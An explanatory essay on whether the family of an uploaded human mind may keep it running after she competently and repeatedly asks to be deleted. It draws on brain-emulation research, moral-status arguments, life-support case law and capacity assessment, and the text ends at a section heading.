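# Keeping an uploaded mind running for its relatives after it has asked to be shut down

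## What is the situation, and how near is it?

An uploaded mind, or upload, is a person's mind run as software. The proposed method, whole brain emulation, is to scan a brain in fine detail and then simulate it on a computer. Nobody has done this for a human being, but philosophers have begun to ask what people would owe an upload, including how its existence should end. One question is whether relatives who love an upload may keep it running after it has repeatedly asked them, with reasons, to shut it down.

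In an invented case, a woman named Marta died at 70. A company scanned her brain at her death and has run the upload ever since, at the speed of an ordinary human mind. Her husband and two adult children talk to her every day and pay for the computers she runs on. After six years, Marta says she wants the company to stop the software and erase every saved copy of her. She is in no pain. She explains her reasons and repeats the request for eighteen months. Her family refuses, and they can keep her running simply by continuing to pay.

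Two variants change facts that may matter. In one, Marta dies and is uploaded at 38, with a six-year-old child. In the other, she is 70, as before, but the company runs her at ten times normal speed. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the Oxford researchers Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. On that view, the fast Marta experiences six years of hosting as sixty, her eighteen months of asking to be shut down as fifteen years, and a day between family calls as ten days.

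### How an upload would work

Neuroscientists already carry out parts of the uploading procedure on small animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how the parts fit together. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living animal, because wiring alone does not show how each cell behaves. The detailed scan comes after death and destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every section with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve the connections.

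Next, software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that it amounts to a very large table of numbers, where the entry in row i and column j is the number of synapses (contact points between nerve cells) from neuron j to neuron i.

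To simulate the brain, programmers then write an equation for every neuron. In a common, simple version, a neuron's voltage rises with incoming signals, leaks away between them and triggers a spike when it passes a threshold. The spike goes to every neuron the map lists as a target. More detailed models add ion channels, hormones and synapses that strengthen or weaken with use. Without such changes in its synapses, an upload could not form lasting memories. Finally, the programmers embody the model by turning sights and sounds into activity in its sensory neurons, and activity in its motor neurons into speech or the movements of a virtual body. Marta's family would see a face on a screen and hear a voice.

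An upload therefore differs from a griefbot, a chatbot or avatar that imitates a dead person using the data they left. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model will probably make something up. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no memory of it. A griefbot might output "please delete me" because similar sentences occur in its training data. But if Marta's emulation is accurate, her request comes from the same thought processes as the decisions she made when she was alive.

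Because Marta runs as software, she can also be paused, saved, copied and deleted in ways that a person with a body cannot. Her state is the set of numbers that makes her up at one moment, down to the voltage of each simulated neuron. In a pause, the company stops the computation and keeps the state, so that she could resume without any time having passed for her. A snapshot is a saved state that someone can start later. A copy is a second running mind started from the same state. It begins with all of Marta's memories and then lives its own life. Deletion erases the state and every snapshot, so that no one can ever start her again.

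Deletion is thus harder than it sounds, since one forgotten backup undoes it. Anders Sandberg, who wrote a roadmap for brain emulation with Bostrom in 2008, told Live Science in *Uploading the Mind* about lesser losses he called "partial deaths", in which an emulation dies and is restored from a backup without its most recent memories. The word "shutdown" covers both pause and deletion, and Marta has asked for deletion. It is debatable whether a pause that nobody ends is any better than death.

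She cannot shut herself down unless someone gives her the means, such as a command that halts the process and wipes the backups. A person in a hospital bed can often refuse food or pull out a tube, but an upload can act only through the channels its programmers have built, which may be no more than a voice and a virtual room. If she stops eating in the virtual room, the computer will keep running her unless someone has programmed it to stop when she starves there. Falling silent would not stop her experience either. Even if she found a way to crash the program, the company could restart her from a snapshot. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could imprison, copy or murder digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside noticing, and they suggest that such minds may need something like child protection services.

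### The assumption that Marta is conscious

The case assumes that Marta is conscious and has the moral status of a human being, which means that she matters for her own sake as much as any human being does. The main argument for that status is Bostrom and Shulman's principle of substrate non-discrimination. It holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in the material that implements them.

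The principle applies only if the experience is the same, and it does not establish that an upload has any experience. To argue that it would, Bostrom and Shulman rely on a separate thesis, that mental states can arise in many kinds of physical system if the system carries out the right computations. They conclude that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also list possible exceptions to the principle. On some theories, a being's relationships can raise its status, as with pets and infants. This is no reason to rank Marta lower, since her family loves her. Equal status also does not require equal treatment in everything. For example, minds that are easy to copy may need different rules about reproduction.

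The most serious doubt concerns the computational thesis. The philosopher John Searle, whose view Bostrom and Shulman reject by name, held that running a program is not enough for a mind. He thought that brains produce consciousness through the causal powers of their tissue, and that a computer simulating the tissue does not gain those powers, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. If he was right, Marta's upload could talk exactly as she did and feel nothing.

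Bostrom and Shulman say that any theory of consciousness should help explain why people have the concept and talk about it, which suggests a reply to Searle. When Marta was alive, something in her brain caused her to say that she was conscious, and an accurate emulation reproduces that cause step by step. If her words were good evidence of experience then, it is hard to see why they should be no evidence now. A follower of Searle will answer that a computer reproduces only the pattern of the cause and not its physical power. This answer has some force, but it does not settle the question, and neither could an interview with the upload, because both sides predict that it will say the same things.

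If the upload is not conscious, most of the conflict disappears. The family would be keeping an elaborate griefbot, and refusing its requests could not wrong it. They would still have to ask whether the program was good for them and whether the living Marta would have minded. If uploads were conscious but had a lower status than human beings, her welfare would still count, though her say over her own life might count for less. If the family cannot tell, their position is awkward, because they could hold a conscious person captive by mistaking her for a machine, or misread what she wants and delete her irreversibly.

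### How near the technology is

No person has been uploaded, and emulating a human brain is still far out of reach. The neuron counts below come from the online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), and the state of the wiring maps comes from its full text. The costs come from *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), an essay by the report's project leader.

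| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 140,000 | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Wiring mapped so far | whole adult brain | a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked |
| Schons's estimate for a first emulation | around $100 million, within three to eight years | about $1 billion, in the 2030s | tens of billions of dollars, by the late 2040s |

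Schons calls the mouse and human estimates optimistic and makes them conditional on success with a smaller brain. He gives the human date a margin of error of a further 20 to 50 years, which would push it to the 2060s at the earliest and perhaps to the end of the century. His cost estimates are no firmer. Elsewhere he extrapolates from the mouse to about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone, more than he allows for the whole emulation. The larger figure assumes current equipment prices, so the smaller one seems to depend on steep price falls. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. For mouse neurons, however, checking alone still costs about $1,000 each, and mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a price of one cent per neuron.

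*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary from the same project, names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, and no laboratory has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, but the hardware is still far beyond a household budget. Schons estimates that even a simple human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics processors. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of natural speed, covered about five minutes of brain time and used wiring that the team had largely guessed from an MRI scan. Marta's family could pay for her hosting only if computing became much cheaper.

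Schons expects the first human emulation to be generic, without any one person's memories and character, because researchers will pool data from many brains. He considers the transfer of a whole identity more speculative still and gives no date for it. His estimate of the late 2040s is therefore for a working model of a human brain, and an upload of Marta in particular would come later, if at all.

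The virtual fly that the company Eon Systems presented in March 2026 is a striking demonstration, but it is far from an upload. Eon announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video in which the virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain is an existing model with about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, and the body is an existing simulation with 87 joints. The program passes signals between the two every 15 milliseconds. The brain steers the body through a handful of output neurons, whereas a real fly has more than a thousand that run from brain to body. The developers set by hand how strongly these neurons affect movement, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Signals from the virtual eyes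 hardly influence behaviour, and learning and hormones are largely missing. Eon concedes that the result does not prove that wiring is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

Critics think it may show less than that. *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained it until the body walked. A worm has about 300 neurons, none of which evolved to move six legs. If training can make a fly body walk using a worm's wiring, a walking virtual fly is weak evidence that its builders have captured a fly's brain. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told the magazine that a random network might do as well, and that Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to check. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering,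 accepted that the model was not a full copy of a fly. Shiu is also a co-author of the emulation report, which discloses that he holds shares in Eon. After a new map of a male fly's nervous system set off a wave of similar demonstrations, Mineault wrote in September 2026 that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains were not conscious. He points out that a wiring map gives the number of connections but not their exact strength or timing.

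*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about "digital minds", meaning any computer systems with subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle. The median estimate of the chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, which gives the assumption about Marta some support. But they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems, so the dates are little help in estimating when an upload like Marta could exist. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

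The ethical question is older than these forecasts. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveyed the moral problems of brain emulation, and the publisher's announcement, Cision's *Can software suffer?*, lists among them when it is right to "kill" or "revive" an emulation. Talking to Gizmodo, Sandberg asked whether people should switch off or indefinitely store emulations whose existence is not worth having or that cannot express their wishes. Marta can express her wishes and has done so for a year and a half. Very little seems to have been written about an upload in her position, which clearly asks to be deleted while the people who love it refuse.

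## Does a competent uploaded mind have a right to be switched off?

Suppose that Marta is competent to make her request, leaving aside how anyone would establish it. The simplest argument in her favour compares her with a patient on life support:

1. A competent human being may refuse life support, even if she will die without it.
2. Marta has the same moral status as a human being.
3. Running the computer is relevantly like giving a patient life support.
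4. So Marta may refuse to have the computer run, and the company must then stop it.

This is an argument from parity. Its conclusion is that uploads should receive the same treatment that human patients already receive, not a special right. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three steps, and the third is the weakest.

### What a competent patient may refuse

The leading English case is the High Court's *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), usually cited as Re B. Ms B was a 43-year-old social work manager. In February 2001 a malformed blood vessel in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down and unable to breathe without a ventilator. She soon began asking her doctors to switch it off. Two psychiatrists found her competent in April and then changed their minds. In August a third found her competent, and the hospital then accepted that she could make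 the decision, but its doctors still would not switch off the ventilator.

They offered Ms B "one-way weaning" instead. Over about three weeks they would reduce the number of breaths the machine supplied, and would not increase it again if she could not cope. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, thought that Ms B had at most a 1% chance of breathing unaided, so the plan meant a slower death. Ms B turned it down because it took too long and did not include painkillers.

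The judge ruled that Ms B was competent and that the hospital trust had treated her unlawfully since August. Under English law, a competent patient may refuse treatment for good reasons, bad reasons or none, and doctors may not override that refusal by appealing to her best interests. The judge found it understandable that the staff had become attached to Ms B, but she concluded that the weaning plan was designed to help them and not her. Doctors who cannot bring themselves to carry out such a wish must find others who will. The Independent's *Miss B* reported symbolic damages of £100. *Comment on Re B*, a legal commentary in the Journal of Medical Ethics, points out that the court examined Ms B's reasons in detail before declaring her competent, although earlier cases had held that a patient needs no reasons. Marta will probably have to explain her reasons too.

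Unlike Ms B, who was gravely disabled, Marta is not ill. The California Court of Appeal's *Bouvia v. Superior Court* (1986) is somewhat closer to Marta's case. Elizabeth Bouvia was 28 and had severe cerebral palsy and painful arthritis. She could move little more than her head and a few fingers. Staff at a public hospital feared that she would starve herself, so they fed her through a nasal tube against her written instructions. She was not dying. The trial judge thought that with enough food she could live another 15 to 20 years, and that those years outweighed her choice.

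The appeal court disagreed and ordered the hospital to remove the tube. It held that the right to refuse treatment does not depend on whether the patient is terminally ill, how many years she has left or whether other people approve of her motives. All three points help Marta, who may have centuries left. But the judges also dwelt on Bouvia's pain and helplessness, and they might not have written so forcefully about a patient who was comfortable.

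Nancy Cruzan was in a persistent vegetative state after a car crash, and her parents wanted the hospital to stop feeding her by tube. Missouri's highest court refused permission because it saw no clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution allowed Missouri to require such evidence. That holding is narrower than a constitutional right to refuse life support, which the case is sometimes cited as establishing.

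Cruzan could not make decisions, so the justices did not have to rule on competent patients. Chief Justice Rehnquist inferred from earlier cases that a competent person has a liberty interest in refusing unwanted treatment, which courts must balance against the interests of the state. He then assumed, for the purposes of the case, that such a person has a constitutional right to refuse lifesaving food and water. He also wrote that a state need not remain neutral when a physically able adult decides to starve to death. Marta resembles a patient refusing treatment because she depends on a machine to stay alive, as Ms B did, but she also resembles the physically able adult because nothing is wrong with her.

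The first step of the argument therefore holds under English and Californian law for patients whose bodies need medical help. American courts have treated protecting innocent third parties as a possible limit, which could matter in the variant where Marta has a six-year-old child.

### The same status, and which human case to compare

The second step rests on Bostrom and Shulman's principle that the material of a mind makes no difference to its status. If it holds, Marta's choices carry as much weight as Ms B's did, but switching Marta off may not have the same effect as carrying out Ms B's choice. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, an article about Sandberg's work, asks whether an emulated being is really dead if identical copies remain. Sandberg told Live Science that death is bad partly because it stops experience and identity irreversibly. Deleting one copy among several leaves a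 great deal behind, but Marta wants the company to erase everything, so for her the right comparison is with death.

Sandberg also writes, in a passage that BioEdge quotes, that if ethics forbids us to pull the plug on a biological human, it forbids us to do so to that human's emulation. He was thinking of damaged emulations, and feared that large numbers of them might accumulate as "patients" who used up resources and had no realistic chance of a cure. His claim seems to count against her, but it applies only if ethics forbids pulling the plug on the biological human. Ethics does not forbid this for someone like Ms B, whose doctors had a duty to see that her ventilator was stopped.

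Equal status supports the view that if we may withdraw life support from a human who competently asks, we may do the same for her emulation. Sandberg's sentence is only a prohibition, so it does not entail this permission, but both rest on the same principle. However, most legal systems forbid doctors to give a lethal injection even to a competent patient who begs for one. If deletion is more like giving the injection than stopping a ventilator, equal status weakens Marta's case.

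### Is stopping the computer withdrawing treatment?

English judges distinguish complying with a patient's refusal of life support from killing her or assisting her suicide. Lord Goff explained the distinction in an earlier case, which the England and Wales High Court quoted in Re B. A patient who refuses life support does not commit suicide, and a doctor who complies does not assist one, because her illness or injury causes her death. A doctor who gives her a lethal injection introduces a new cause of death and kills her. A doctor who hands her a lethal drug to take herself assists a suicide.

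A technician who cuts Marta's power at her request might be withdrawing treatment, while one who overwrites her files seems to be killing her. If the company gives her a command that erases her and she uses it, the company seems to have assisted a suicide.

Cardiologists face a similar problem with implanted devices. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* describes a broad consensus in medicine that doctors may withdraw life-sustaining treatment if the patient wants this. Yet doctors can find it harder to deactivate an implanted device than to remove a breathing tube, because they cannot neatly separate the device from the patient. Some writers call this the "biofixtures" argument, meaning that the device may have become part of the person.

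In *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy*, an anonymous survey in Germany, most respondents were prepared to deactivate a pacemaker at a patient's request. They were more reluctant when the patient's heart could not beat adequately without it. About 60% would deactivate it if such a patient was actively dying, and about 30% if the patient was terminally ill with around three months left. Those who refused feared causing distressing symptoms, being responsible for an immediate death, or getting into legal trouble. The first fear would not apply to Marta, because an upload would feel nothing when its computation stopped, but the second would apply fully. Since her prognosis is open-ended, the survey suggests that few cardiologists would be comfortable with her request. Their discomfort is evidence of how doctors feel about deactivation, not of whether it is killing.

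The ethicist Daniel Sulmasy proposed a more principled test, which *Is Left Ventricular Assist Device Deactivation Ethically Acceptable?* describes in discussing implanted heart pumps. He looks at what a device does, not whether it is inside the body. Sulmasy divides treatments that supply a lost bodily function into replacements and substitutes. A replacement takes over the function so completely that it belongs to the patient as an organ does, while a substitute does the work without becoming part of the body's own system. Stopping a replacement, such as a transplanted heart, would be killing, whereas stopping a substitute can count as withdrawing treatment. The article also lists features that mark a replacement, drawn up by Rady and Verheijde, which the table applies to Marta.

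| Feature of a replacement | Transplanted heart | Pacemaker | Marta's computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to changes in the organism | yes | partly | yes, since they compute every change in her |
| Grows and repairs itself | yes | no | her simulated synapses change, but the chips cannot mend themselves |
| Needs no external electricity | yes | no, it runs on a battery | no |
| Needs no control by an expert | yes | no | no |
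| Is compatible with the immune system | with the help of drugs | not an issue | does not apply |
| Is physically integrated into the body | yes | partly | she has no other body for them to join |

The computers resemble a substitute in needing electricity and expert control, and a replacement in their responsiveness. The last two features hardly make sense for them, because Sulmasy's distinction presupposes an organism that exists apart from the device and has lost some function. Ms B would remain for a while, unable to breathe, if a doctor disconnected her ventilator, but no one would be left if the company halted Marta's processors. In this respect, Marta's hardware is more like a body or a brain than a ventilator.

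But there are two reasons to see the computers as life support rather than as Marta's body. First, the company can pause her and move her to other machines, much as a nurse can exchange one ventilator for another, and nobody can change bodies like that. Second, the woman whom the company scanned died of a disease at 70. If the upload is the same person, the computers have kept her from the consequences of that death for six years, and stopping them lets the disease take its course. The second argument fails if a new person came into existence when the software first ran, because that person has never had a disease.

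The philosopher Jeff McMahan distinguishes killing from letting die in another way, which does not depend on what counts as Marta's body. He argues that people who withdraw aid let someone die, rather than kill them, if they were providing the aid themselves and it still required their continuing effort. The company and Marta's family provide the electricity, repairs and payment she needs every month, so on McMahan's account they would be letting her die if they stopped. That seems the best description of halting the computation, but it does not describe deletion.

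### If the hardware is her body

If the hardware is Marta's body after all, electricity is more like food than like a ventilator. That does not defeat her claim, because the California Court of Appeal allowed Bouvia to refuse tube feeding. A person's authority over her own body includes a say over what others put into it to keep it going. If Marta may refuse power and maintenance on those grounds, the machines will stop once the power is cut off.

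The legal version of this argument is shakier. Ms B sued for trespass to the person, and the American right also grew out of the rule that a doctor who touches a patient without consent commits battery. In *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on this history when it rejected a constitutional right to help with suicide. The Court said the right it had assumed in *Cruzan* came from that legal tradition and was not simply deduced from an abstract idea of autonomy. Nobody touches Marta, but her lawyer could reply that a company computing every step of her thoughts against her will intrudes on her more deeply than any feeding tube. That is a good reply, but a court would have to extend the law to accept it.

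Refusing support also achieves less for Marta than for a patient on a ventilator. The patient dies without any further act once doctors stop the ventilator, but Marta's saved state remains after the company cuts the power, so she is only paused. To make the shutdown permanent, she would still need either a ban on restarting her or a further act that erases her.

Destroying Marta's saved state ends her life, even though she is not conscious at the time. Cremation harms no one because a corpse is beyond recovery, but Marta's saved state is like a patient in deep hibernation who would certainly wake. This is still true if the company first withdraws support and then deletes the files as a separate step.

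The right to deletion depends on the case for assisted dying. Justice Compton argued forcefully for assisted dying in a separate opinion in Bouvia. He had no doubt that Bouvia wanted to die, and he thought that a right to control one's own destiny should include the right to enlist help in making death quick and painless. Supporters add that the patient's consent, the doctor's motive and the outcome can all be the same whether the doctor removes a tube or gives an injection, so it is hard to see why the method should matter so much. Opponents answer that the injection makes the doctor the cause of death, and that permitting assisted dying generally would endanger people who are easily pressured into asking for it.

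Marta needs an unusually broad version of the supporters' case. Oregon's law requires a terminal illness, and Dutch law requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. She meets neither condition. A 2020 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court fits her case better. It held that the right to a self-determined death does not depend on being ill and includes the freedom to seek help from people willing to give it, though it did not oblige anyone to help.

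Marta's family is begging her to stay, which makes it more credible that the request to shut down is her own. People usually fear the opposite pressure, that tired or greedy relatives will talk a sick parent into dying. A general rule for uploads would also have to cover those whose families resent the hosting bill.

### Whether she may choose to die at all

The objections so far accept that competent people may end their own lives and dispute only what help others may give. Some critics reject that premise. They hold that human life is inviolable, so nobody may intentionally end an innocent life, including their own. They still allow a patient to refuse treatment that is futile or too burdensome, even if she knows she will die sooner, provided that death is not her aim.

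In *The case of Ms. B*, the legal scholar Keown (2002) argues from this standpoint that English judges have stated the right to refuse treatment so broadly that it seems to include a right to commit suicide, and to have doctors assist by withholding or withdrawing treatment. On the day of the judgment, the Christian Medical Fellowship (CMF, 2002) made the related complaint that personal autonomy was coming to outweigh the sanctity of life, and that the court had implied that the hospital had a duty to arrange for the ventilator to be switched off.

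Compton, who wanted the law to go further, partly agreed with Keown's diagnosis. He said his colleagues had to "dance" around the fact that Bouvia wanted to die. Marta's wish to die can't be avoided in the same way, because hosting imposes nothing on her except the life it sustains, whereas Ms B could at least describe the ventilator as a burden in itself. If life is inviolable, Marta's request is suicidal and the company should not delete her.

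It is less clear that the company must keep running her. A ban on killing forbids an action. A healthy human being stays alive without help when doctors obey the ban, but the company could obey it by doing nothing, and Marta would stop. To reach the family's conclusion, a defender of inviolability needs a further duty to sustain competent people against their will whenever they refuse support in order to die. Someone might accept that duty, but it is much more demanding than a duty not to kill.

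The philosopher J. David Velleman reaches a similar prohibition from Kant's ethics, without relying on religious belief. In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), he argues that what is good for a person matters only because the person has value, which he calls dignity. If Marta had no value, nobody would have a reason to care whether her life went well. If she ends her life because she would be better off dead, she destroys the person whose value made that benefit matter. Velleman makes an exception for people whose pain or decline is already destroying them as rational agents, since death may then protect their dignity. Marta reasons well, so the exception does not cover her.

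Velleman's argument applies only to people who choose death for their own benefit. If Marta thinks that her life properly ended at 70, or that the dead should not go on taking up their children's time, she may not be weighing benefits to herself. A determined Kantian could reply that she would still be treating herself as disposable. A second objection is that Marta has dignity because she can govern herself by reasons, and ignoring what she has decided with that capacity is a strange way to honour it. Velleman can reply that respecting a capacity hardly includes helping to destroy it, and neither side can easily refute the other on this point.

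Even if Velleman is right that Marta would wrong herself by dying, it does not follow that other people may force her to live. Kant himself classed suicide as a breach of a duty to oneself, and he did not think that others could enforce such duties as they enforce duties owed to them. Velleman's argument gives Marta a reason to reconsider and may give an engineer a reason not to help her die, but it gives much less support to relatives who want to compel her to live.

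Marta's opponents might argue that she cannot give away her right to life because it is inalienable. Joel Feinberg answered this argument in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978) by distinguishing between alienating a right and waiving it. A person alienates a right if she gives it up for good, as she would by selling herself into slavery. She waives it if she keeps the right but releases someone else from a particular duty. A homeowner who invites a guest inside waives her right to keep him out, but she still owns the house. Feinberg argued that a person can waive her right to life even if it is inalienable, because choosing to die exercises her authority over her life rather than surrendering it.

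On this account, Marta can release the company from its duty not to end her life, and she can withdraw the release at any moment until the deletion is complete. Deletion would end the right itself, but Marta, unlike the slave, would keep the choice until then. The more important limit is that her waiver would only permit the company to delete her without wronging her. It would not oblige an unwilling company to do so.

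Transhumanists, who hope that technology will free people from the limits of the human body, may not side with Marta's family. The philosopher Buben (2023) reports in *Dying to Live* that nearly all of them defend individual freedom in medical choices, which makes them unlikely to oppose assisted dying. His own subject is cryonics, preserving bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. Preservation works best before the brain deteriorates, so some people want it to begin before they die. In the early 1990s the mathematician Thomas Donaldson, who had a brain tumour, asked the Californian courts to allow this. They refused, ruling that it amounted to assisted suicide and was a matter for the legislature. Donaldson did not regard it as suicide, because he saw it as his only chance of staying alive.

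Buben defends the practice as a last resort for people with progressive brain damage, partly on the grounds, taken from Minerva and Sandberg, that it may pause a life rather than end it. That defence doesn't help Marta, because her brain is already safe in storage and she wants it gone. A footnote is more useful to her. In it, Buben suggests that worries about waking in an unbearable future count for less if suicide is still possible there. The same is true of uploading. Gambling on a longer life is much less attractive if the uploaded person can never end it, so even an enthusiast for digital immortality has reason to want the option of being switched off.

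### Why refusing her amounts to confinement

Relatives who refuse to help an able-bodied person die do not cause her to go on living, and she can keep thinking about the decision without them. But Marta's relatives pay the company to compute each further month of her experience, and she would stop if they did nothing.

Bouvia's judges described her as imprisoned by her own helplessness, which nobody at the hospital had caused. Marta's helplessness is partly due to the program's design, since the company could add a command tomorrow that lets her halt it. If the company withholds that command after eighteen months of requests, it is confining her.

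People can be confined in comfort, as they are under house arrest, so the comparison with prison can hold even though Marta has her own rooms and daily visitors and no one is cruel to her. Her family may have a better objection, which is that a released prisoner goes somewhere else, whereas Marta would cease to exist, so "confinement" is just a harsh name for keeping her alive. But whether or not the word fits, the comparison shows how much control other people have over her. They determine that she will live through each further day, and she has no means of ending the arrangement. The authorities do sometimes hold people to prevent suicide, but usually for a short time and because they suspect that illness has distorted the person's judgment. If Marta is competent, that justification does not apply.

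Even lawful imprisonment does not remove the right to refuse treatment, and Marta has not been convicted of anything. In *Thor v. Superior Court (Andrews)*, a prison doctor sought permission to treat a quadriplegic prisoner named Andrews against his will. The trial court ruled that Andrews had a right to refuse, and the Court of Appeal rejected the doctor's petition, relying on *Bouvia*. The California Supreme Court agreed with both courts in 1993. The state could not use medicine to keep Andrews alive in prison without his consent.

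Marta's confinement could also last far longer than his. Biology limits how long doctors can keep an unwilling patient alive, and the California Court of Appeal was still appalled that Bouvia might have to endure another 15 to 20 years. Marta has no such limit, and in the variant where the company runs her fast, she would experience even more time.

Marta does not need her husband or children to shut her down themselves. In Re B, no individual doctor had to switch off the ventilator, but the hospital had to find someone who would. Marta's relatives could likewise let a willing engineer do it. If they or the engineer believe that deletion is killing, they may refuse to delete her. But that belief gives them no reason to pay for another month of computing, and she has a strong claim that they should at least let the computers stop.

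## How should a request for shutdown be tested, and who should decide?

Marta's right to refuse support depends on her being competent, so someone has to establish whether she is. Doctors do the same when a patient refuses life-saving treatment. They ask whether she has decision-making capacity, the ability to make the particular choice in front of her. She can have capacity even if they would choose differently.

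The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out the standard American account of capacity in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). A patient with capacity can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate her own situation and its consequences, and reason about the options. Under the similar test in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. Assessors must presume that she has capacity until someone shows that she lacks it. They must try every practicable way of helping her to decide, and they may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice.

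### Applying the tests to Marta

Marta seems able to communicate a choice, since she has made the same request for eighteen months. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, treats frequent reversals caused by illness as a possible sign of incapacity, and she has made none. But all her words pass through software that the company controls, so an assessor needs a separate channel to her and a way to check that nobody has altered her words.

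To show understanding, Marta should explain in her own words what deletion does and why nobody could undo it. She should also know what the company could do instead, such as pausing her, running her more slowly, changing her surroundings or repairing known faults. Appelbaum advises assessors to check first that someone has given the patient the relevant information. Here the company would have to tell Marta about defects in its own product, which it may be reluctant to do.

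Marta could have trouble retaining the information if the company has restored her from a snapshot, because she would lose every conversation since the snapshot. Under the Act, a person who remembers the facts only briefly may still be able to decide, so a memory fault would not disqualify Marta if she could hold the facts in mind long enough to choose. If she kept forgetting that she had asked to be shut down, but made the same request each time for the same reasons, that would be fairly good evidence that the request was hers.

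Appreciation is harder to test. A patient can recite the facts about a disease without believing that she has it, and courts do not accept decisions made on that basis. For an upload, some of the facts are in dispute. Suppose Marta says that the real Marta died six years ago and that she is only a copy. A hospital patient who claimed to be dead would probably be deluded, but Marta's claim is a respectable position on personal identity, and an assessor who failed her for it would be judging her philosophical views. She would fail, however, if she believed that deletion would return her to her old body.

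Depression can also affect appreciation. Bursztajn, Harding and colleagues argue from clinical experience in *Beyond Cognition* that patients with severe mood disorders may understand a drug's risks and benefits but still fail to appreciate the benefits. Marta might correctly list every alternative to deletion yet be unable to imagine that any of them would make a difference to her. The English test does not list appreciation separately, so an assessor would have to consider it as part of using and weighing information.

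The test of reasoning covers only how Marta reaches her choice. If she says that her children arrange their lives around her, the assessor can ask whether she would still want deletion if they called only once a month. Either answer is acceptable if it is consistent with the rest of what she says. If she drops each reason as soon as someone questions it and gives another, the assessor should look for another cause of the request.

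### A wish to die and a good explanation

Marta's family may say that no one in her right mind would ask for this, but if assessors counted the wish to die as proof of incapacity, no request could pass. Appelbaum discusses a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who refuses an amputation because she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor thinks she has become confused and depressed. Appelbaum answers that neither condition rules out a competent decision, and that the doctor must test the four abilities. In the research he reviews, 20 to 25% of patients admitted to hospital with depression were impaired in at least one element of capacity, compared with about half of those admitted with acute schizophrenia. Even a diagnosis of depression would therefore not settle whether Marta has capacity.

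A fluent explanation doesn't prove capacity either. In *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence*, Gutheil and Bursztajn (1986) warn that incapacity in depression, mania, paranoia and anorexia can be subtle enough to deceive assessors and courts. Doctors often miss less subtle cases too. Appelbaum cites a study of 302 medical inpatients in which as many as 48% may have lacked capacity, but their clinical team had identified only about a quarter of those patients.

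Assessors also disagree. In another study that Appelbaum cites, five doctors watched the same videotaped assessments and agreed no better than chance. Their kappa score, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.14. In related work, giving doctors explicit legal criteria raised the score only to 0.46. Structured interviews usually produce more agreement, according to Appelbaum, who discloses that he earns fees from sales of materials for the most widely used one.

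In practice, assessors demand more of a patient as the likely consequences of her decision become more serious. Some writers object to this sliding scale, and one awkward result is that the same patient may be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Marta's case is unusual because both mistakes are grave. If the assessors wrongly fail her, she may have to live for centuries against her will, but they can correct that mistake later, unlike a wrongful deletion. This is a good reason to test her thoroughly and more than once, but not to set a standard that hardly anyone could meet.

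### How stable a wish to die is

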